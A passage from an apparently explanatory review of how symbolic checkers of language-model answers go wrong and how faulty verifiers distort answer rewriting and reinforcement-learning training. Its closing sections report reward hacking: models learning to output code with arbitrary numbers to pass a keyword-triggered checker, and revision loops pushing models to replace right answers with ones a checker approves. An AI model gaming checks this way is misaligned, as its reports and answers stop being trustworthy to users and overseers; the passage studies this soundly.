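More recent work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) outlines how weighted MaxSAT could cover conflicts among three or more claims, any two of which are consistent, though ordinary solvers cannot yet handle the general version of this approach. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026) uses a solver to choose the missing premise of an argument. Because the logical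 links between statements are uncertain, it averages the results over many possible sets of links.

*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim in dispute. Its program compares three chains of reasoning from the same model, finds a claim on which they differ, and asks a separate model to work out that claim without seeing the candidate answers. The program keeps the majority's answer unless this check refutes a step behind it. Over 4,868 questions, the program corrected 63 wrong answers and made 29 right ones wrong with one model, and corrected 38 and made seven wrong with another. Average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in both cases.

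### Why no fixed rule is always best

Many checkers always side with the knowledge base. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, analyze similar fixed rules for a language model that answers questions from supplied facts, called the *context*, as well as from its own knowledge. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. Let π be the share of contexts that are right. If a rule scores S(1) on right contexts and S(0) on wrong ones, its average score is

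S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

which is a straight line in π.

Which method works better depends on how often the contexts are right. In tests with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods were scored by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A plain prompt that lets the model use both sources scored 70.5 with right contexts and −63.9 with wrong ones. Astute RAG, which relies more on the model's own knowledge, scored 40.1 and −8.4. If half the contexts are right, Astute RAG does better, averaging 15.9 against 3.3 for the plain prompt. If 90% are right, the plain prompt does better, averaging 57.1 against 35.3. The two methods score equally when about 65% are right.

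Someone who knows π can choose the best rule for each value. The best achievable score therefore follows the highest of several straight lines at each point, which forms a convex (upward-bending) curve. A fixed rule's score can touch this curve but falls below it wherever another rule would do better. The proof assumes that only the share of right contexts changes, while the kinds of mistakes stay the same.

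By Bayes' rule, the odds that the context is right and the model wrong depend on how often each source is right in such conflicts, and on any evidence that is more likely if one source is right than if the other is. The size of the disagreement is not enough to decide which source is wrong. A *symmetric* measure gives the same value when the two sources swap places. If the register names Dana and the generator names Lee, the distance between the two reports is the same whichever is true.

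Symmetry alone does not prove this conclusion. If the register's mistakes were usually small and the generator's usually large, the size of a conflict would help identify which one was wrong. Pham Van and Tran's proof therefore also assumes that the measure is statistically independent of which source is right. They tested this assumption on AdaCAD, a method that gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. With Llama-3.1-8B and wrong contexts, the average weight was 0.345 when the model's own answer was right and 0.343 when it was not. The weight was somewhat higher for wrong contexts than for right ones, so it helped to detect conflicts. But when the context was wrong and the model's own answer was right, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the plain prompt.

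### The GRACE benchmark

Pham Van and Tran built the GRACE benchmark to separate a model's stored knowledge from the information in its context. They took questions with answers in the Wikidata knowledge graph and paired each with four different contexts. The main test had 675 questions, or 2,700 cases.

Their own system first prompts the model six times for relevant facts from memory. A small trained network estimates how likely each of these notes is to be true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The model then reports separately what the context states and what it recalls from memory. Another trained component estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the estimates for answers from the context to the user's value of π and gives an answer only if the best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right.

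| Context | Plain prompt | Astute RAG | Pham Van and Tran's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70.5 | 40.1 | 64.3 |
| A needed fact missing | 37.3 | 24.6 | 44.1 |
| Needed facts replaced by wrong ones | −63.9 | −8.4 | 17.9 |
| Right and wrong facts together | 46.5 | 30.4 | 55.0 |
| Overall | 22.6 | 21.7 | 45.3 |

The best existing method scored 29.4 overall with Qwen. With Llama, the new system scored 35.0 and the best existing method 27.5. In mixtures of right and wrong contexts, the new system led by about 26 points with Qwen when a quarter of the contexts were right, but the lead almost disappeared when nearly all were right. In these tests, the system used the true value of π, which a company would have to estimate. The system's trained parts also learned from other GRACE questions.

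It gained nothing where the model had little useful knowledge. On new types of questions with unaltered contexts, it scored 2.7 with Qwen, statistically indistinguishable from the plain prompt's 4.0. On questions about housing law, where the model alone was wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. Raising π to 0.99 increased its score to 8.8. Consulting a model that knows little about the subject can do harm if the system trusts it too much.

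GRACE studies a language model reading a knowledge graph, not a separate checker that applies formal inference, so it applies to checkers only by analogy. The context corresponds to Acme's register and the model's own knowledge to the generator's claim, but nothing in GRACE corresponds to a faulty translation or a faulty rule. The argument about straight lines carries over to a checker that always sides with its knowledge base, as long as only the share of correct entries changes, but the gains may not be the same size.

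### When is it better to ask?

Finding the more likely culprit does not settle what the checker should do, because the two possible errors may have very different costs. Let w be the probability that the generator's claim is right, A the cost of a false acceptance, B the cost of a false rejection and h the cost of asking a person who knows the answer. The expected costs are:

- Accept the claim: (1 − w) × A
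- Reject the claim: w × B
- Ask: h

If asking is impossible, the checker should accept the claim only when w is above A / (A + B). Asking is cheaper than accepting when w is below 1 − h/A, and cheaper than rejecting when w is above h/B. The checker should therefore ask when

h/B < w < 1 − h/A.

Such a range exists only if h, the penalty for asking, is less than AB / (A + B). If h is larger, the checker should always choose without asking.

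Suppose that wrongly accepting Lee as chief executive would cost Acme $1,000 on average, wrongly rejecting Lee would cost $100, and calling the board secretary costs $20. The checker should reject the claim if w is below 20%, accept it if w is above 98%, and call the secretary in between. After one contradiction, w is 11%, so the checker should reject the claim. After two independent contradictions w is 43%, and after three it is 75%, so in both cases the checker should call. If the later generators only copied the first, w is still 11% and a call isn't worth the cost.

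If nobody could reach the secretary, the checker should still reject the claim after three independent contradictions. The claim is probably right by then, but accepting it has an expected cost of $250, compared with $75 for rejecting it.

The same formula applies to a checker that withholds its verdict without asking anyone, with h as the penalty for leaving the user without an answer. Pham Van and Tran score an abstention exactly halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. Under that scoring, C. K. Chow's 1970 decision rule implies that a system should answer only if its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right. If one of two candidates had to be right, the likelier one would always have at least a 50% chance, and abstaining would never help. On GRACE both sources can be wrong, so abstaining can help, and doing so in doubtful cases improved the score by 3.0 to 5.9 points over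 always answering.

These thresholds need probabilities that match how often claims are right. ClashEval is a separate test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts. On it, Pham Van and Tran's system with Llama gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. At Acme, a checker with that bias would call the secretary about many claims that it should reject.

The person may also be wrong. If the secretary gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, the expected cost of asking after two contradictions rises from $20 to about $26. But one call can settle many later conflicts over the same entry. If ten more users are likely to ask who runs Acme, the call costs less than $2 per question and becomes worth making after the first contradiction.

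## In what ways are checkers wrong, and how often?

The Acme calculation used invented error rates of 2% for register entries, 0.1% for rules, 10% for the generator's answers and 5% for translations. Researchers have audited some of the knowledge bases, test sets and translation methods that real checkers depend on, and several of the rates they found are much higher.

| Source of error | Example at Acme | Usual mistake |
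|---|---|---|
| False or outdated fact | The register still names Dana after Lee has taken over | Both |
| Rule that excludes too much | "Acme has one chief executive at a time", although it has appointed two | False rejection |
| Rule that allows too much | "Every board member may sign contracts", although only the chair may | False acceptance |
| Unfaithful translation | "Lee runs the Canadian branch" becomes "Lee is chief executive" | Either |
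| Content outside the vocabulary | "Dana may sign contracts of any size" becomes "Dana may sign contracts" | False acceptance |
| Fault in the solver | The solver returns "unsat" for formulas that can all be true | Either |

False acceptances are harder to notice than false rejections because no contradiction appears when a checker approves a wrong claim. A false rejection leaves a contradiction that somebody can investigate, and belief revision starts from contradictions.

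### False and outdated facts

How often a stored fact is wrong depends heavily on what kind of fact it is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers edit, to write quiz questions for language models. An audit of 557 questions about more obscure subjects included about 120 web checks, with these results for some of the kinds of fact:

| Kind of fact | Share that passed the web check |
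|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% |
| Founding year | About 95% |
| Founder | 75% |
| Sculptor | About 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

The samples averaged only about a dozen checks per kind of fact, and editors probably pay less attention to obscure subjects, so the figures don't describe Wikidata as a whole. But the high error rate for headquarters makes sense, because companies move. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. Chief executives change too, so an error rate of 2% may be too low for Acme's register. If 20% of its entries were wrong, a single contradiction would raise the probability that the entry about Dana was wrong to 63%, instead of 12%.

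Other entries had been wrong from the start. For the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*, Wikidata named the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the artist, Alberto Giacometti. A checker that relied on this entry would reject the right answer and accept the foundry. When the auditors corrected a handful of such answers, models that had been marked wrong on those questions turned out to be right.

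In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) present CLAIRE, a program that searches Wikipedia for passages that contradict a given fact. They ran it on 700 random facts from the English edition. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. From this they estimate that at least 3.3% of facts contradict another one, with a margin of 1.7 points either way. The share of facts that are false may be higher or lower, because one of two conflicting statements may be right, and a false statement may conflict with nothing else in the encyclopedia.

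Wikipedia gives conflicting dates for when François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault. A table gives 1492, the year he was born, but he received the title in 1515. A fact-checker that stops at the first relevant passage will approve or reject the 1492 date depending on which passage it finds. Semnani and colleagues found that contradictions like this affect 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark based on Wikipedia.

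Finding these conflicts automatically is still difficult. Given one fact that conflicts with the rest of Wikipedia and one that does not, the best system ranked the conflicting one as more suspicious only about 75% of the time.

### Errors in the answer key

When researchers test a model, the answer key serves as a knowledge base and can be wrong in the same ways. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined 1,749 examples from fact-checking benchmarks. Language models picked out suspicious labels, and people then inspected 344 examples. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the full set. The true shares may be higher, since people would not have inspected a wrong label that the models agreed with.

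Answer keys also go out of date. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied question sets about subjects that change quickly. Of the annotation errors they found, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed since it was recorded, and 10% because the cited page no longer supported the recorded answer.

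Experts also make mistakes about things that never change. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, along with the physicists' solutions. They gave the problems to several AI agents, including one based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

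Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, so only one of the original marks against it was justified. Most of the conflicts therefore came from errors in the answer key, even though world experts had written it. The same thing happened when Hall and colleagues used their checker to test GPT-5.5. The comparison with the physicists' solutions would also have missed any error that Astra and a physicist shared.

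### Rules that exclude or allow too much

Wikidata has rules about which kinds of thing can have which properties. For example, only certain kinds of subject can have a "notable work". *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports that Wikidata contains about 6 million violations of such rules, and that many of the statements that break them are true. One of these true statements is that Max, a dog, is known for the film *The Mask*. Wikidata flags it as an error because the "notable work" rule does not list individual animals among the permitted subjects.

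A badly chosen set of categories can also make a checker report a contradiction where none exists. AWS gives the example of a policy in which each customer must be either a veteran or a teacher, so a customer who is both produces a contradiction. Using a separate true/false variable for each category fixes this.

Other rules allow too much. Wikidata arranges its classes in a hierarchy, and each "subclass of" link works as a rule that whatever belongs to the narrower class also belongs to the broader one. One bad link made "video work" a subclass of "video recording", which Wikidata describes as a technique. Through that link, every film counted as a "condition", and a checker that followed the hierarchy would have approved that classification. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, confirmed overly general links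 in some other parts of Wikidata.

Checking each link separately can leave false chains in a hierarchy. Peng and colleagues had language models review the links one at a time, and the models reasonably accepted that books are a kind of communications medium. But the cleaned hierarchy still has a chain of links from "book" to "state".

To resolve the remaining violations, Peng and colleagues first revised the rules and then deleted every fact that still broke them, some 30 million facts or about 7% of the original set. The result contains no violations, but their evaluation doesn't show how many of the deleted facts were true.

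Rules are hard to summarize with a single error rate, because one bad rule may affect millions of facts or none. The kind of mistake also depends on the claim being checked, so the false rule about beta-blockers described earlier can cause both false acceptances and false rejections.

### Translations that change the meaning

FOLIO is a set of logic problems that pairs each English sentence with a formula. When *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) ran the original formulas through the SMT solver Z3, the result differed from the problem's official answer 18% of the time. Most of these differences came from wrong formulas, but the curators also corrected 8.4% of the official answers. The error rate for a single formula is probably below 18%, because each problem uses several. If errors are independent, then even when 95% of formulas are right, all ten formulas in a ten-step argument are right only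 60% of the time.

Long sentences are much harder to translate than short ones. *FOL-Proof* tested three small language models, which matched the reference formula for 66% to 74% of translations on three standard benchmarks. On a new set of longer sentences, each with seven to ten predicates, they matched it for only 23%. Another 43% were malformed, so a program would reject them. The remaining third were well-formed but wrong, and a solver would have accepted them. Larger models would probably do better.

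Asking a language model to review the formulas did not solve the problem. On the longer sentences, the best of the small models approved 98.8% of the correct formulas, but also half of the wrong ones. *FOL-Proof*'s own grammar-based check made no mistakes on the same test. When a reasoning program received only certified translations, every answer it gave was right. But one uncertified sentence blocked a whole problem, so the program answered between 25.5% and 70.2% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

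Even this method sometimes certified a formula that most readers would consider wrong. It accepted "no A is P" as a reading of "some A is not P", so at Acme, "some invoices are not paid" could become "no invoice is paid". The grammar permits this reading, but people hardly ever mean it.

### Translating there and back

A different test needs neither a grammar nor a reference formula. In the method of Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, a language model works in three steps:

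1. It translates a rule from English into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original.
3. It translates the new English version into a second formula.

A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a language model decides which step went wrong, and the program repairs that step and tries again, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law.

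| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% |

The original formula was right more often than the first column of percentages suggests, because steps 2 and 3 can also go wrong. When Claude diagnosed its own failures, it traced the failure to step 1 in only 25% of the repair rounds for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules.

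Passing the test doesn't prove that a formula is right either. If step 1 drops a condition, the new English version will lack it, and so will the second formula. The two formulas then agree with each other but not with the law. Amrollahi and colleagues looked for such cases by having a separate model compare the original English with the new version. Across all the repair methods they tried, it found a serious mismatch in about 16% of the rules that passed and 28% of those that failed. That model is unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is a rough figure.

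A language model's diagnosis of which part of a checker is at fault can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Amrollahi and colleagues first instructed GPT-5.2 to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error. It identified step 1 as the error in 83% of the rounds for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When they instructed it to consider all three steps together on the same failed translations, the share attributed to step 1 fell from 85% to 9% for traffic rules and from 96% to 16% for wildlife rules. Most of the original step 1 diagnoses therefore came from the wording of the instructions. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final rates rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

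Exceptions were among the rules that no method could repair. Step 2 often turned a rule that suspends a duty in some situation into a positive statement, and step 3 then reversed its meaning. Exceptions also caused the trouble in the airline's refund policy.

Translation includes matching each name to the right entry, which can fail even when the logic is simple. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) compared 76 facts written by language models with Wikidata. The program reported 26 as contradicted, but in 24 of these cases it had confused one entity with another. It also confirmed none of nine claims about who had influenced whom, because Wikidata records few such relationships. Mismatches like these mostly cause false rejections, as when a checker looks up the wrong Acme and rejects a correct answer about the right one.

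### What the vocabulary leaves out

Sometimes no faithful translation exists, because the checker has no symbol for part of the claim. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. Suppose the policy has variables for having a note and for being allowed to hand in work late, but none for whether the note is fake. The translation then drops "fake" and records only that the student has a note. Under the rules a note is enough, so the finding is Valid.

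Requiring several translations to agree would not help here, because all the translators have to use the same vocabulary and would leave out the same word. AWS says the finding will probably list the fake note among its untranslated premises. It advises customers to treat such lists as a warning, but an application that checks only the verdict will miss the warning.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026) measured how often a similar gap lets errors through in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They had a language model turn 112 short texts into argument graphs, which show how the statements in a text support or attack each other. The output format listed the permitted values for some fields, such as the type of each statement. It accepted any text for the type of reasoning behind each argument, although the instructions asked the model to use a standard list.

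The model never broke the rules for fields with listed values. In the free-text field, 27 of its 385 arguments had a label that was not a real type of reasoning, and these errors affected 24 of the 112 graphs. Neither the exact checking program nor a language-model reviewer could detect these errors, because neither had a list of valid labels.

The reviewer was less reliable than the exact program in other respects. It found almost all the structural errors that Bąba and Chudziak planted in correct graphs, but it also objected to 9.8% of the graphs without errors, and for 6.2% its verdict changed when it saw the same graph again. The exact program made neither kind of mistake. The program could also catch the remaining errors if it had a list of the permitted labels, but somebody first has to notice that the list is missing.

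Missing vocabulary is easier to detect when translators substitute something else than when they leave a gap. Amrollahi and colleagues' formal vocabulary for Texas law had close to 200 predicates but still lacked some that the rules needed. The model sometimes chose one substitute in step 1 and another in step 3, and the solver then reported that the formulas differed.

### Faults in the solver

The four suspects in the Acme case did not include the solver, because the analysis assumed that the contradiction was real. A solver with a bug could report one that doesn't exist. The effect depends on which of the checker's two queries it gets wrong:

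- If it wrongly returns "unsat" for the knowledge base with the *negation* of a claim, the checker approves a claim that does not follow.
- If it wrongly returns "unsat" for the knowledge base with the claim itself, the checker rejects a claim that contradicts nothing.
- If it wrongly returns "sat" for either query, the checker misses a proof and may withhold a verdict that it should have given.

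Bąba and Chudziak note that even mature proof checkers have had bugs that made them accept invalid proofs, but they give no rate. Such bugs are probably the least common source of error in an ordinary checker, because many people use the same few solvers and the queries are often easy. For example, Z3 answered each of Amrollahi and colleagues' queries in under a second. But when checkers share a solver, one bug can affect many of them at once.

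Designers can also check the solver's work. A "sat" answer comes with values for the variables, and a simple program can often substitute them into the formulas to see whether the formulas hold. For an "unsat" answer, some solvers can write a proof for a separate program to verify.

A checker that treated a timeout as "no contradiction found" and approved the claim would also accept any false claim whose query timed out. *FOL-Proof* instead counts a timeout as no verdict, and by default it gives Z3 three seconds per comparison.

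### Claims that follow from the facts and still mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a checker can approve misleading claims even when its facts, rules, translation and solver are all correct, because people draw conclusions from a sentence that do not follow from it in formal logic.

In their main example, the knowledge base contains one true statement, A: tariffs for France will go up 10%. The checker receives the claim that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries, which has the form "A or B". The checker approves this claim because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But people who hear "A or B" usually take it to mean that A and B are each possible. They will conclude that other countries may face higher tariffs, which nothing in the knowledge base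 supports.

The Acme version is worse. The original knowledge base entails that Dana is chief executive, so it also entails "Dana or Lee is chief executive". A chatbot with low confidence might well give this answer, and the checker would approve it. The user would then think that Lee might have the job, which the knowledge base rules out.

Belief revision can't fix this. In the tariff example, the stored statement is true and the claim does not contradict it, so there is no belief to give up. The problem is that the formula doesn't match what people understand the sentence to mean.

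Chan and colleagues propose *claim expansion* instead. A language model lists the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim, and the claim scores higher the more of them the checker can verify. "Dana or Lee" would score badly because the checker would find no support for the conclusion that Lee might be chief executive. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may list irrelevant or biased conclusions.

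Chan and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that designers could add a second test to the logical one. They reply that requiring claims to pass both tests would exclude sensible conclusions that don't strictly follow. For example, people told that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates rightly conclude that it may not. If passing either test were enough, the misleading claims would still get through. The same example shows a problem for claim expansion. Readers of the honest claim that the Fed may raise rates will conclude that it may not, but the checker won't be able to derive that, so the honest claim will lose points.

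Another objection is that people who want to mislead prefer plain falsehoods to carefully built "or" sentences. Chan and colleagues answer that automated systems could learn to produce whatever passes the filter. The last objection is that the checker could show users how it derived each claim and let them judge. But many users won't read a derivation or recognize the problem in it, and those who ask a language model to read it are relying on a language model again. This reply is convincing for the general public, but an auditor who saw that "Dana or Lee" rested on "Dana" alone would probably recognize the problem.

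Chan and colleagues list five kinds of misleading claim, and a few more solver queries would catch most of their examples. In four of the five kinds, the claim is weaker than something the knowledge base entails. If a claim has the form "A or B", the checker can test A and B separately. In the Acme example, it would find that the knowledge base entails "Dana" and contradicts "Lee", and it could give the user the more precise answer. ARc's existing tests should catch another of the five, a conditional that is true only because its "if" part is false. If ARc translates the "if" part as a premise, it will return Impossible instead of Valid.

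Extra queries would not catch every case. Chan and colleagues also discuss a sentence saying that John fought with Marilyn "and decided to break up with her." Most readers will assume that the fight came first and led to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence would still be true, and neither would be weaker than what the knowledge base contains. To catch this, a checker would need a record of when things happened and why, and a rule that readers take "and" to mean "and then".

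Chan and colleagues did not measure how often approved claims mislead people. They cite "or" statements from a Federal Reserve press conference and news reports, which show that such statements are common. But the speakers in those examples seem to have been unsure, in which case "or" misleads nobody. The risk is greatest when the knowledge base contains a definite answer and the generator gives a vaguer one.

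## What does a mistaken checker do to the model it corrects or trains?

A wrong verdict does more damage when it changes a model's behavior. A program can send the verdict back to the generator, which rewrites its answer until the checker approves it. Developers can also train a generator on the verdicts, either by rewarding answers that pass or by using only those answers as training data. Training has a wider effect than rewriting a single answer because it affects every later answer the model gives.

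### Rewriting answers until they pass

An and colleagues tested answer rewriting on policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the rules. Whenever ARc did not find an answer Valid, a language model used ARc's feedback to revise it. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from answers that the rules had neither supported nor contradicted. For these, ARc gives one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong, so the model can add the missing condition.

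These figures are counts of ARc's approvals, so the same program gave the feedback and graded the result. In a second experiment, An and colleagues gave several checkers the same task on ConditionalQA-logic, with up to ten rounds of revision. The set includes 14 questions that human annotators marked as unanswerable from the source text.

| Checker giving feedback | Approved at first | Approved after ten rounds | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer |
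|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three language-model judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 |
| One language-model judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 |

The single judge ended up approving almost everything, including an answer to every unanswerable question. ARc was far more cautious, but the three judges did not approve about 43% of the revised answers that ARc approved. The judges may have been wrong in some of those cases.

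Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT similarly. When a chain of reasoning failed, the generator received the formulas, premises and errors for each step and wrote a new chain. Precision is again the share of passing chains with the right final answer.

| Dataset | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy of all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
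| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, but accuracy never rose by more than 1.4 points, and on ProofWriter it fell. Rewriting mostly produced arguments that VeriCoT could verify rather than more accurate answers. These arguments can still be useful because readers can inspect them. But on ProofWriter, a pass became weaker evidence of a correct answer, as the share of all chains that passed with a wrong answer rose from 2.7% to 6.0%.

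### How a right answer about Acme becomes a wrong one

Suppose Lee has replaced Dana as Acme's chief executive, but the register still names Dana. A user asks who runs Acme, and the chatbot correctly answers "Lee".

1. The translation produces q. The knowledge base entails not-q, so the finding is Invalid, and the feedback lists the register entry and the rule about having one chief executive.
2. A language model receives the answer and the feedback. An and colleagues' prompt presents the feedback as an explanation of "why the original answer is incorrect", so the model has no option to defend the answer. It writes "Dana".
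3. The translation now produces p. The knowledge base entails p, so the finding is Valid, and it cites the register entry as support.
4. The application sends "Dana" to the user.

The checker refuted the right answer, Lee, and proved the wrong one, Dana, so the wrong answer looks better verified. But both verdicts rest on the same register entry, so the proof adds no evidence that Dana has the job. The prompt also tells the model to return only the revised answer, so the user never learns that the chatbot first named Lee. A prompt that described the feedback as a conflict and allowed the model to keep its answer would at least leave the disagreement visible.

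A mistaken checker does more harm as generators improve, because a larger share of the answers it rejects are then right. If it rejects a right answer because of a mistranslation, the model may be able to fix the problem by rephrasing, but a misread or outdated fact is more dangerous. Hall and colleagues' checker rejected 40 GPT-5.5 answers. A loop that rewrote all of them could have corrected at most three and spoiled up to 37.

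### Training on answers that pass

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to choose training data for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one version on about 1,200 chains of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had passed VeriCoT and a language-model judge, and another on randomly chosen chains. The first version then went through preference training on about 900 pairs of chains, each with one that had passed and one that had failed, which made the passing chains more likely.

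| Training | BioASQ pass rate | BioASQ accuracy | ProofWriter pass rate | ProofWriter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random chains | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Chains that passed | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Chains that passed, then preference training | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Training on chains that passed the checker, rather than on random chains, raised accuracy by 1.2 points on BioASQ and 3.8 on ProofWriter, without an answer key. Preference training then raised pass rates by four to five points but barely changed accuracy. Rewriting also improved pass rates more than accuracy.

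A filter can also pass a checker's blind spots on to the model being trained. If VeriCoT can't translate a certain kind of argument, no example of it reaches the training data. At Acme, a filter based on the old register would discard every chain that names Lee and keep those that name Dana.

### Rewarding formulas for making sense

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses formal verification directly as a reward. The system translates requirements into linear temporal logic, which can express statements such as "whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, the car eventually stops". During training, the model earns points if its output is grammatical, and more if the formula is neither a contradiction nor true in every case. It loses points if the program has to repair the output.

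No part of this reward compares the formula with the requirement. After training, 86.2% of the outputs passed all the checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. The checks missed 71.6% of the wrong outputs. The model often attached a condition to the wrong part of the sentence, which changed the meaning but still left a sensible formula.

The reward was still useful, since only 18.2% of outputs matched the reference without it. It probably helped because a model that avoids nonsense also gets the meaning right more often. But a model could earn the full reward by answering every requirement with the same harmless formula. This model did not do this, perhaps because it had first learned from about 180,000 worked examples and so rarely tried such answers.

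### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Common methods compare each reward with the average for that question, then make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose the checker accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

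J = 1 − a − b.

If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers (a) and rejects 10% of right ones (b), a right answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Training still favors right answers, but less strongly. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right, and below zero wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

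A register might list 1,000 companies, and for each one the model might sometimes name the current chief executive and sometimes the previous one. If 2% of the checker's verdicts are wrong at random, the current name gets an average reward of 0.98 and the previous name gets 0.02. J is 0.96 for every company, so training favors the current name in all 1,000 cases.

Suppose instead that 20 entries are out of date and the checker makes no other mistakes. J is then 1 for 980 companies and −1 for the other 20. The average is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, as before, but for those 20 companies training favors the wrong name. Random errors average out over many samples, but more training reinforces the wrong names from the outdated entries. A model gets the highest reward by predicting what the register says, which always earns 1, while a model that is always right earns an average of 0.98.

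Training can strongly reinforce the wrong answer even if the model rarely gives it at first. If seven of eight answers name Lee and one names Dana, only the answer naming Dana earns a reward. The usual formula subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the answer naming Dana a score of +2.6 and each of the others −0.4.

### Experiments with imperfect checkers

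In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the formula for J by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against unit tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. They repeated each setting five times and measured the share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Problems solved after training |
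|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of right answers. False acceptances did somewhat more harm than false rejections at the same rate. When J fell just below zero, the model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems.

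Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerates random errors. They reversed all the verdicts on a question and chose the affected questions afresh each time. With up to 20% of questions affected, the average loss was under one percentage point, though the margins of error allow for a larger loss. They also varied false acceptances and false rejections separately, but their design could not show which is worse. Either kind of error alone gave every answer to an affected question the same reward, so the model learned nothing from that question.

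None of these errors followed a pattern that a model could learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two models for 500 steps with each kind of faulty checker, then tested them on 500 new sums. Before training, the models got 21% and 16% right.

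| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
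| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords had different effects because they led the models to answer in different ways. A model that starts with "Certainly" can still do the sum. To use the word "python", the models learned to write computer code and then give an arbitrary number as its result. Every such answer earned a reward, so they lost the ability to add.

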